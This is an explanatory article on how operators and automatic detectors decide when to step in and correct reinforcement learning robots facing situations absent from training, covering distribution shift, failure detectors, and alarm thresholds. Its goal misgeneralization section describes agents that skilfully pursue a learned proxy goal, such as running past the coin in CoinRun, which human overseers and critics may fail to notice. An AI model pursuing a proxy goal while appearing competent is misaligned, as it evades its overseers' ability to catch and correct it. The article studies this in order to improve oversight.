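# Human intervention to correct a trained reinforcement learning agent in situations absent from training

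## Why a trained agent fails in situations it has not met

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions one after another. It may move a robot arm, steer a car, balance a power grid or operate a computer. An agent meets only some of the situations in training that it will later face, and it may act badly in the others. The operator, a person who watches the agent, can then stop it, take over the controls or tell it what to do instead. Any such action taken while the agent is running is an intervention.

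A human intervention can rescue the current task, and a recording of it can be used to train the agent so that it needs less help next time. How well each works depends on why the agent failed. Most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, many of which first learned by copying human demonstrations and only later, if at all, from reward.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A household robot might have the task of carrying a mug from the kitchen table to the dishwasher rack. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the mug stands, how the arm is bent and whether the dishwasher door is open. The robot can't access the full state directly, so it relies on an observation, such as camera images and readings from its joints. An action is a motor command for the next fraction of a second. After each action, the state changes and a reward function returns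 a number. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple reward, which is 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 at all other times. The mug robot would receive 1 when the mug stands in the rack.

The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

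$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.37, so a robot that takes longer to reach the rack receives less discounted reward than one that goes straight there.

A value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation, or from an action taken in it. The mug robot gets no reward until the end of the task, so the critic estimates the value of the situations before then. It should give a high value to a mug held firmly above the rack and a low value to a mug rolling across the floor.

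The policy and the critic are usually neural networks fitted to the agent's training experience. This fitting constrains their outputs in situations similar to that experience. If every mug in training stood upright in daylight and the agent now encounters one lying on its side under a red lamp, the policy still outputs an action and the critic still outputs a value, but neither is guaranteed to be sensible.

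Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA often predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it takes new camera images.

### What counts as an intervention

A compact definition comes from Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*. Their model of the operator has two parts. The gate $g$ is the probability that the person acts at a given step, and the human policy $\pi_h$ determines what the person then does. Both may depend on $\tau$, the recent history of states and actions. With $\pi_\theta$ for the agent's own policy, the policy that actually runs is

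$$\pi'(a \mid s_t, \tau) = g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a \mid \tau) + \bigl(1 - g(\tau)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

The formula determines whether the person's or the robot's command reaches the motors. If $g = 0.2$, the person's command is used with probability 0.2 and the robot's with probability 0.8, and the two are never averaged. A gate of 0 means full autonomy, and a gate that stays at 1 for a while is a takeover. The formula also covers an emergency stop, where the human policy always picks "hold still". A spoken redirection ("the blue mug, not the white one") fits less neatly, because the agent still chooses the motor commands and only its instruction changes. It is still an intervention because it redirects the agent mid-task.

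The equation implies that any recording contains only the states that $\pi'$ reached with the person's help. In a pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and supplied about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 recorded steps, an average gate of about 0.2. A robot with that much help may look competent largely because the operator keeps it away from the states where it fails.

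Other kinds of human input do not change what the agent does in the current attempt. In a demonstration, the person does the whole task while the agent's policy is not running, so the recording shows situations that a competent person gets into, which are seldom the ones where the robot gets stuck. A rating judges the agent's behaviour without replacing any of it, and a change to the reward function affects only later training. These categories can overlap afterwards, because engineers can turn a correction, the better action that a person supplies during an intervention, into a demonstration, negative feedback on what the agent did just before, or extra reward.

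### Before and after deployment

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's life cycle into four phases. In development, specialists define the task, the states, the actions and the reward. In learning, people who know the task rate the agent's behaviour, suggest actions, state preferences and give demonstrations, and they may forbid some actions. In evaluation, they decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or needs a different problem definition. In deployment, the agent does its job, and the developers choose whether it keeps learning, keeps a fixed policy, or retrains when its environment changes. An agent can return to an earlier phase.

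Operators intervene mostly during learning and deployment, and their interventions serve different purposes in each. During first training, the agent is bad at nearly everything and almost every state is unfamiliar, so the operator's help mainly steers it towards actions worth trying. After deployment, the agent has already passed some test, so an intervention points to something that training and evaluation both missed. The pilot study with eight participants concerned first training. Wang and colleagues studied deployment, using 16 two-armed robots on eight real tasks that included restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots started from a pretrained VLA, and their own attempts and occasional human interventions were used to train a shared policy that reached 95% average success. This is post-training, the further training of a policy that can already do the task to some degree, and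 it lets learning and deployment run at the same time. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other, because a mediocre correction can do more harm to a policy that already works than to one that has just started learning.

### How a situation can be new

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the situations met in use and those met in training. The name hides a good deal. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

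$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

From left to right, the factors are the starting state, the observation $o$ that a state produces, the action that follows, the next state $s'$, and the reward $r$. Any factor can change while the others stay the same. The change can happen between training and use, during use, or both. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless the researchers state which factor they changed and when.

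Robot researchers have measured the effects of several of these changes on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible differences in object positions, and good policies score above 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in seven ways, including changes to the lighting and the arm's starting pose, to create 10,030 variants. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models in 93,800 attempts, using 22 disturbances at three strengths and undisturbed attempts at the same tasks for comparison. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them.

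**Unfamiliar observations.** An agent can fail because its camera has moved, even when the objects in front of it are in their usual places. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that learned by imitation, scored 97.1% on the standard test. Its score fell to 59.7% when Fei and colleagues moved the camera, but only to 92.4% when they changed the background. A version without the camera on the robot's wrist fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the outside camera moved, so the full version had relied heavily on the wrist camera's close-up view. Of the disturbances Chen and colleagues tested, blocking part of the view lowered success the most, on average to a third of the policies' undisturbed rate.

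Some changes of this kind don't show up in individual images. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that used to start on the left 70% of the time and now starts there 30% of the time, but whose camera has also become mirrored. The agent sees "left" as often as before, so the change is only detectable when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way. An automatic failure detector that checks images one by one would miss the change.

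**Changed dynamics.** The same command in the same state can have a different result because the gripper pads have worn smooth, the mug is full or, for a car, the road is icy. In the closest tests, by Chen and colleagues, policies kept about 70% of their undisturbed success when the tests altered how objects move, and 48% when they delayed the robot's commands. Dropping commands reduced success less than delaying them for all seven policies. The experiments did not simulate worn rubber or ice, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of such changes.

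The change can also be in the robot's own computer. If a manufacturer compresses the network to fit a cheaper chip, the action probabilities can shift even though the kitchen is the same. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of robustness studies and found none that tested this.

**A changed task or preference** can make a trained behavior wrong. Suppose the household now wants mugs in the sink. The robot sees and moves well but puts the mug in the rack, which is wrong only because the standard of success has changed. If neither the observation nor the instruction indicates the new preference, even a highly skilled robot cannot discover it, and somebody has to tell it.

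**An agent can fail when familiar parts appear in a rare combination.** The robot has trained with full mugs and with open doors, but never with both together. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. The benchmark's successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), reports that five policies scored between 70% and 99% under either of two changes alone, but between 9% and 13% under both. If the effects of the two changes were independent, OpenVLA-OFT would have kept about two thirds of its success rate, but it kept an eighth.

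That last result is somewhat doubtful. The test used only eight tasks, and five quite different policies all had success rates near one in eight, as would be expected if the combination left only one task solvable. Fei and colleagues provide better evidence for the general point. They tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 repetitions and found that the model consistently did worse than it would if the effects of the two changes were independent.

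### Small errors that grow

An agent can also reach a situation absent from its training even when the kitchen has not changed. If the robot grips the mug a centimetre too high, the mug tilts. The robot's demonstrators always gripped correctly, so the training data contain no tilted mugs. Its next movement is therefore a worse guess than its last, and the mug tilts further. Each error moves the robot to a state its training data cover less well, where the next error is more likely and probably larger. This problem, called compounding error, is the standard weakness of policies that learn by imitation.

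Long tasks are hard even when slips are independent. An agent with a steady 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step gets through 50 steps about 60% of the time, but through 300 steps only 5% of the time. Compounding makes matters worse, because the chance of a slip is 1% only on the familiar path and rises as soon as the agent leaves it. (A later section on learning from corrections by imitation gives the formal bounds.) In the fleet experiment by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning gained most over imitation on tasks that take three to five minutes, which fits this pattern.

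Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as distribution shift, since every factor in their equation is the same as during training and only the agent's path has changed. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but the operator still sees a robot in a state it cannot handle.

Learning from reward helps because the agent learns from its own mistakes as well as from error-free demonstrations, but only from the mistakes it makes in training. Looking more often does not reliably help either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested robots under five kinds of mid-task change. Average success was 21.6% when the robots finished each action chunk before looking again, 24.1% when they looked after half a chunk, and 19.2% when they looked after an eighth.

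### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In all the cases so far except the changed task, the agent becomes clumsy. An agent can also stay skilful but do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as well as before. Going right had earned as much reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

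One formal test for goal misgeneralization requires that the reward in the new environment be low and that the agent's path be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of mechanisms with no goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which rules out cases where it could not have done better.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the designers have to know which two features to separate in training, and a kitchen may have hundreds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's learned goal can be predicted from how it was trained, using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

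An operator may not notice this kind of failure. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to intervene when a robot's progress stalls, but an agent moving quickly toward the wrong place does not appear to stall. The critic's reward predictions may not reveal the failure either. In CoinRun, the critic had learned its own proxy goal, tied to a location, so it could keep predicting reward where there was none.

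Robots do something similar. When Zhou and colleagues took a bottle of salad dressing off the table, the robot arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. Fei and colleagues asked a robot for tomato sauce in a scene where the instruction during training had always been to get alphabet soup, and the robot tended to reach for the soup.

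These failures are harder to interpret than they look. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised action sequences, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes the same behaviour and warns that it does not by itself establish memorisation. Fei and colleagues concluded that OpenVLA-OFT largely ignores language. But when Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, that policy's success rate fell to almost zero, which would be odd if the words had no effect. Some of the failures are also better evidence of a wrong goal than others. Several of these policies cannot grasp an object that has moved a short way from its usual place, so the grab at the empty spot may only reflect that inability. The soup example is better evidence, since the robot went about a sensible task that nobody had asked for.

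### How far better training has closed the gap

Scores on the LIBERO-Plus tasks have risen since 2025, when the best policy that Fei and colleagues tested reached 79.5% over all changes. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% for its own policy, whose training includes predicting how the robot's actions will change the scene, and 85.7% for π0.5, a widely used VLA. Those totals pool all the test tasks. A plain average over the seven kinds of change puts π0.5 ahead, at 86.5% against 83.4%, because the newer policy scored only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. Which policy is more robust in a home therefore depends on which changes are likely there.

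Policies still handle changes in the middle of a task less well than the best overall scores suggest. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on 22 changes made before an attempt and 20 made during it. The mid-task changes lowered scores by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Even the most resilient policy fell from 98.5% to 81.8%.

Training with reinforcement learning has not been enough to prevent these failures. RIPT-VLA, which was post-trained with reinforcement learning, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT. It also lost 27.8 points under the mid-task changes, slightly more than the average policy. This is one system, and its results probably show only that practice under the original conditions teaches a policy to handle those conditions.

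Training under varied conditions helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 extra successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with an unusual starting pose. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 received ten extra runs on each of eight training tasks and was then tested on tasks left out of that extra training. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a shifted camera. The camera results may differ because the first policy had much more extra data. These results suggest that a handful of corrections can teach a robot to avoid an obstacle, but that a new viewpoint requires far more.

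### Matching the response to the novelty

The effect of even a simple intervention depends on the agent. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested a program that paused the robot after a mid-task change, without human involvement. The pause raised success by 19 to 28 points for four policies and lowered it by 16 for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five by 17 to 41 points, presumably because those movements suited a scene that no longer existed. Returning the arm to its earlier pose made little difference to four of the five.

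When a change is lasting, rescuing the agent is not enough. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, suggests that a large change in dynamics may justify retraining from scratch, and that a change in what the owner needs raises the question of how to change the reward function. The table applies the same reasoning to the other kinds of novelty. Its pairings are judgements based on the evidence above, and no experiment has compared all the responses.

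| What is new | The mug robot | Response that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observation | Someone has knocked the camera | Rescue now, and further training on varied views if the change will last | Varied data raised camera success from 55.6% to 92.8% for Fei and colleagues |
| Changed dynamics, passing | The mug is unusually full | One-off rescue | The old policy will fit again tomorrow |
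| Changed dynamics, lasting | The gripper pads have worn smooth | Withdrawal from use until repair or retraining | Every attempt carries the same fault |
| Changed task or preference | Mugs now go in the sink | New task definition, then further training if the agent needs it | The agent is succeeding by the old standard |
| Rare combination | A full mug and an open door together | One-off rescue, with further training if it recurs | Success on each part says little about the whole |
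| The agent's own small errors | A high grip has tilted the mug | Rescue, and further training on the recovery | Clean demonstrations contain few recoveries |
| Wrong goal, skills intact | It fetches whatever stands in the mug's usual place | Withdrawal from use, then training that separates the goal from its stand-in | A rescue fixes one attempt and leaves the goal as it was |

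## Deciding when a person should step in

Before a person can step in, someone or something must notice that the robot is in trouble. In an operator-run gate, a person watches the robot constantly and takes over when they see fit. In an agent-run gate, a program monitors the robot and calls the person when a warning signal gets too high. This frees the person's attention, but the program must detect trouble in the situations least covered by the agent's training.

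### Watching or waiting for a call

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) describe a typical system in which the operator decides when to step in. The operator stands by with a virtual-reality controller while a robot scoops rice, puts a pen in a box or folds trousers. Pressing a trigger overrides the robot at once, and releasing it gives control back. They leave the timing to the operator because the takeovers become training data, whose quality strongly affects the resulting policy. A person may also spot problems that nobody built a detector for, such as a robot that moves skilfully but fetches the wrong object.

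Relying on a person to watch the robots and decide when to step in scales badly. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to supervise three simulated robot arms at once, each threading a ring over a peg. When the participants decided when to step in, they did nothing but watch and intervene, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots requested help, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests. The robots then completed 9.2 tasks per session, and the participants stepped in 7.9 times instead of 10.6.

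An agent-run gate with a poor detector can be worse than no gate. The same participants also used SafeDAgger, an older method, which interrupted them 22.1 times per session with only 3.0 tasks completed. The study is small and its robots had learned by imitation, but it suggests that the choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice between a human gate and an automatic one.

### Four kinds of detector

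ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree. Engineers draw several random samples from the same demonstrations and train one copy on each. At every step, each copy outputs an action, and the program calculates the variance of these actions. Suppose five copies of the mug robot's policy output sideways gripper movements of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 cm. The variance is 0.004. If a mug is lying on its side and the outputs are 3, −2, 0, 1 and −4 cm, the variance is 5.84, and the robot should probably call for help.

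The copies differ most where the demonstrations barely constrain them. But they can share mistakes because they all learned from the same demonstrations. If every copy has learned to reach for the mug's usual place, they will all predict the same grasp there even when the mug has moved. Copies of a large VLA also need a lot of compute, so some detectors draw several actions from one model and measure their spread. This still slows the robot. Drawing ten actions took 1.5 times as long as drawing one for the VLA π0, and 2.2 times as long for its variant π0-FAST.

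**Distance from the training data.** Moletta and colleagues' robot has a network that condenses its camera images and arm position into a list of 1,056 numbers, $x$. They calculated the average $\mu$ of these lists over the training data and the covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers normally vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is then

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

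The distance is large when an observation departs from the average in ways that were rare in training. In one rice-scooping trial, the weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon got stuck outside the bowl, while two better policies began the trial at around 40. But Moletta and colleagues found that policies with similar distances could perform quite differently. The distance also jumped near the end of the better policies' trials, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook its camera, so an unusual image doesn't always mean that the task is going wrong.

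Comparing the whole attempt so far with successful demonstrations, instead of judging one moment, removes some of these false signals. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does this with a detector called FLOAT, which matches the robot's observations to those in each successful demonstration, finds the closest overall match, and uses the remaining difference as its warning score. A robot that briefly looks odd but then carries on normally should still match some demonstration fairly well.

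**A critic's estimate of success.** A situation can be familiar and still dangerous. Threading a ring over a peg is hard even for a robot that has seen it many times, and a novelty detector has no reason to flag it. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a critic, which learns from recorded steps to satisfy

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a goal state} \\ \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

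on average, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the robot's policy would choose next. The risk is $1 - Q$. This isn't quite the probability of failure, because the discount $\gamma$ also penalises slowness. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a $Q$ of about 0.61 and a risk of 0.39.

A critic's estimates are reliable only near its training data, so Hoque and colleagues use its risk estimate only when the novelty score is low. When the novelty score is high, the system calls a person regardless of the estimated risk.

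**The model's internal features.** A large model's internal features may distinguish success from failure even if its actions don't show the difference. *SAFE* (2025) tests this on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Its detector is a small network that computes a failure score from the VLA's last-layer features, before the VLA converts them into an action. The detector trains on attempts that people have labeled as successes or failures, and they don't need to mark when an attempt went wrong. It adds less than a millisecond per decision.

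In one vision-language-action model (VLA) on simulated tasks, the features of failing attempts clustered in the same region regardless of task. If that pattern held generally, a detector trained to recognise failure on some tasks could also recognise it on others.

### How well the detectors work on new tasks

*SAFE* compares many detectors on four simulated benchmarks, testing each on tasks used in its training and on held-out tasks. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, the percent chance that a random failed attempt gets a higher warning score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50. The table shows averages for some of the detectors.

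| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its own output (two benchmarks only) | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Distance to the most similar recorded moments | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE's simpler version | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The distance detectors do well on familiar tasks but lose much of their advantage on new ones. On one benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance detector's score fell from 88.4 to 52.8, which is barely better than guessing. This makes sense because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it correctly. Detection based on the spread among sampled actions scores lower on familiar tasks, but its score hardly changes on new ones. The SAFE detector performs best on new tasks on average, although other detectors beat it on some benchmarks.

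In the LIBERO simulator, failed attempts run until time expires while successful ones stop early, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would look perfect. To keep this from skewing the comparison, the researchers cut the attempts at each task to the same length before scoring them.

Results on a real robot are much weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks at a time. No detector scored above 64 on the held-back tasks. Successes and failures were also no longer visibly separate in the model's features, perhaps because the real tasks could fail in more varied ways. A score of 64 is better than guessing, but it would not be a good reason to leave a robot unattended.

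FLOAT has a much higher reported score, but in an easier setting. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks, over 20% better than the best earlier method they tested. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. The detector had 50 demonstrations of each task and was recalibrated in each round of testing, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not naturally extend to them.

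FLOAT's more detailed results are also less impressive. It scored 94.5% on pouring marbles but 80.2% on hanging a mug, where it missed 22% of failures and raised false alarms in 18% of successful attempts. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to 93.7%, so the headline figure probably comes from a different set of trials. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually hung it up. In another attempt, the alarm came well after the failure had begun.

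### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

Someone has to choose how high a detector's score must be before the system calls the operator. The simplest gate uses one threshold, calling the operator when the score rises above it and returning control to the agent when the score falls below it. If the score hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

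Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculate what this costs the operator. If each switch takes $\ell$ units of time, an attempt has $C$ switches, and the operator performs $D$ actions of one unit each, the total burden is

$$B = \ell C + D$$

Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and take $20\ell + 20$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of units per switch. Two takeovers of ten actions each provide the same amount of help but take $4\ell + 20$ units. If the operator has to walk over to the robot and each switch takes 30 units, the totals are 620 and 140 units.

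LazyDAgger reduces the switching with two thresholds. The operator takes over when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ greatly from the operator's. The robot regains control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. While the operator is in control, this difference can be measured rather than predicted, by comparing the operator's actions with those the robot would have taken.

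Hoque and colleagues tested this on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded fabric, with ten attempts per method. LazyDAgger succeeded 8 times with 21 switches. SafeDAgger, which uses the same rule for requesting help but a single threshold, succeeded twice with 53 switches. The LazyDAgger operator performed more actions, 43 against 34, but had a lower total burden as long as a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't request help when it should have, which a better rule for returning control can't fix.

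### Fitting the threshold to the operator's time

ThriftyDAgger sets its novelty and risk thresholds according to the operator's availability. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot should call for help. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the robot's past states exceed it. With $\alpha$ at 1% and 1,000 past states, about ten exceed each threshold. The robot calls for help when either score exceeds its threshold. It gets control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past states.

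Each threshold gets the full budget, so the total number of switches can be nearly twice what the operator asked for. In the simulated ring task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

Both signals helped. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot's autonomous success rate was 73%, compared with 49% when Hoque and colleagues removed either signal and 57% when the operator chose when to intervene. However, ThriftyDAgger's operator performed about 44 actions per successful training attempt, compared with about 20 for the operator who chose when to intervene, so some of the improvement over the 57% rate may come from more human data.

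A budget that lets the robot call for help in 1% of states controls the rate of calls only in conditions like those the robot has already met. If someone moves the camera, far more states may exceed the novelty threshold. The calls would be justified, but an operator who had planned for 1% might not be able to answer them all.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a stated limit on false alarms. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful attempts by the mug robot and will accept false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. They note the highest warning score in each attempt and sort the 99 results. The threshold is the score at position

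$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts and $\alpha$ is now the false-alarm target. The robot calls for help if its score exceeds the 95th smallest.

A new successful attempt brings the total from 99 to 100. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The score exceeds the threshold only at ranks 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. But this 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings. With only 99 attempts, the true rate for a particular robot could easily be 3% or 8%.

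The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation never uses a failed attempt. A detector that assigned each attempt a random number would meet the 5% limit but catch only 5% of failures. A robot confidently carrying the wrong mug to the rack could have a low warning score throughout, and no threshold based on successful attempts can rule that out.

Even the limit on false alarms depends on the new attempt resembling the recorded ones. *SAFE* uses a version of the method whose threshold changes during the attempt. When this version was calibrated on familiar tasks and applied to new ones, false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. Yu and colleagues tested another detector with a conformal threshold, and it wrongly flagged a large share of successful attempts. They attribute this to the robot's varied starting positions and large workspace, which made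 the attempts too different from one another.

### When a call is worth its cost

A 5% false-alarm rate might be far too high for a robot that rarely fails, or needlessly strict for one that handles glass. The right threshold depends on what a call and a failure cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the attempt will fail without help, $L$ the loss from a failure, $q$ the chance that help prevents it, and $c$ the cost of help. Help saves $pqL$ on average, so calling is worthwhile when

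$$p > \frac{c}{qL}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call takes 2 minutes of the operator's time, a broken mug takes 30 minutes to clean up, and help works 80% of the time. The robot should then call whenever its chance of breaking the mug is above $2/(0.8 \times 30)$, or about 8%, even if it will probably succeed without help.

The threshold is sensitive to all three quantities. If the operator has to travel and a call takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 83%. If a failure would stop a production line for ten hours, it falls to 0.4%. A late alarm lowers $q$. If help arrives when it can prevent only one failure in ten, the threshold is 67%, and most calls take more time than they save.

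The value of answering alarms also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose each alarm in FLOAT's results on hanging a mug counts as one call. If 10% of attempts would fail, about a third of alarms are genuine. If only 2% would fail, about 8% are genuine, and answering alarms roughly breaks even in this illustration. A detector can therefore become less worthwhile as the robot improves, even if the detector's accuracy stays the same.

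The rule also requires a probability, which most of these detectors don't produce. The simpler SAFE detector adds up a value at every step, so its score can rise far above 1. FLOAT's score is a matching cost. Engineers could estimate this probability by grouping past attempts by score and counting how many in each group failed. But those failure rates come from familiar conditions, so they are least reliable when something new happens.

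### Rationing alarms on a power grid

The burden a call places on the operator can also depend on how many others the operator has just received. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, included this in a competition for agents that run a simulated power grid. The agents, many of them trained by reinforcement learning, reroute electricity and adjust power plants to keep lines from overloading. An overloaded line eventually disconnects, which pushes its load onto others and can cause a blackout. The agents could also warn an operator of an expected loss of control.

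The operator's attention is represented as a budget of at most 3 units. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units per day. An agent can therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but after that only about one every 16 hours.

An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Any later leaves the operator no time to study the problem, and any earlier is too vague. The ideal is 35 minutes. If an agent raises an alarm $m$ minutes ahead, within the permitted window, its alarm score is

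$$100 \left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm names the right one of three regions and 0.67 if it doesn't. An alarm 25 minutes ahead earns 60 points for the right region and about 40 for the wrong one. A blackout with no valid alarm costs 200 points, and a scenario without a blackout earns the full 100. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

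False alarms carry no direct penalty. An agent that avoids a blackout gets its 100 points however many alarms it raised, so the only reason to hold back is that it may need the budget later. This is a reasonable model of a busy control room, except that no person answers the alarms and an alarm doesn't change what happens on the grid. The competition rewards agents for predicting their own failures, but it doesn't show whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented them.

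### Calling a program before a person

An agent-run gate can also pass control to another program and save the operator for what that program can't handle. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, do this while a robot is learning by reinforcement learning. Most of the help in this kind of training goes to attempts that are safe but getting nowhere. Their detector therefore looks for a lack of progress. If $V_t$ is a critic's estimate of how close the robot is to success, from 0 to 1, and $\Delta V_t$ is its latest change, the warning score is

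$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step, $K$ is the number of recent steps counted, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the robot has made none for five steps. Ignoring the weights, the score is 0.07 if the robot is stuck at a value of 0.3, but only 0.01 at 0.9, close to the goal. A brief dip while the gripper adjusts its hold mostly cancels out once the robot recovers the lost progress.

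When the score gets too high, the program searches its record of past interventions for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a promising state that followed it. On five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, down from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a system in which the operator decides when to take over. Deng and colleagues report this as a 57% reduction in human interventions. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, that is a difference of seven successes in a hundred, which could be chance.

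*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, supports the saving in human effort better than the gain in success. It compared UniIntervene and HIL-SERL again on a partly different set of tasks. Both succeeded 83.7% of the time, but people controlled 18.8% of steps with UniIntervene and 54.0% with HIL-SERL. This test may not be fully independent of the first, because UniIntervene's human-control figures for the tube and whiteboard tasks are identical in both papers, while HIL-SERL's figure for the whiteboard task roughly doubled.

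UniIntervene's detector stays fixed while the robot learns, so it can keep interrupting a policy that no longer needs help. UniIntervene++ instead learns its gate during training. At each decision point, it estimates the value of three choices: leaving the robot's policy in control, steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or running a hand-structured program for the task. Both kinds of help carry a small penalty to discourage unnecessary use. The system also regularly lets the policy run without help for a while, because constant help would hide any improvement.

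Average success was 89.7%, and people controlled only 0.77% of training steps. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

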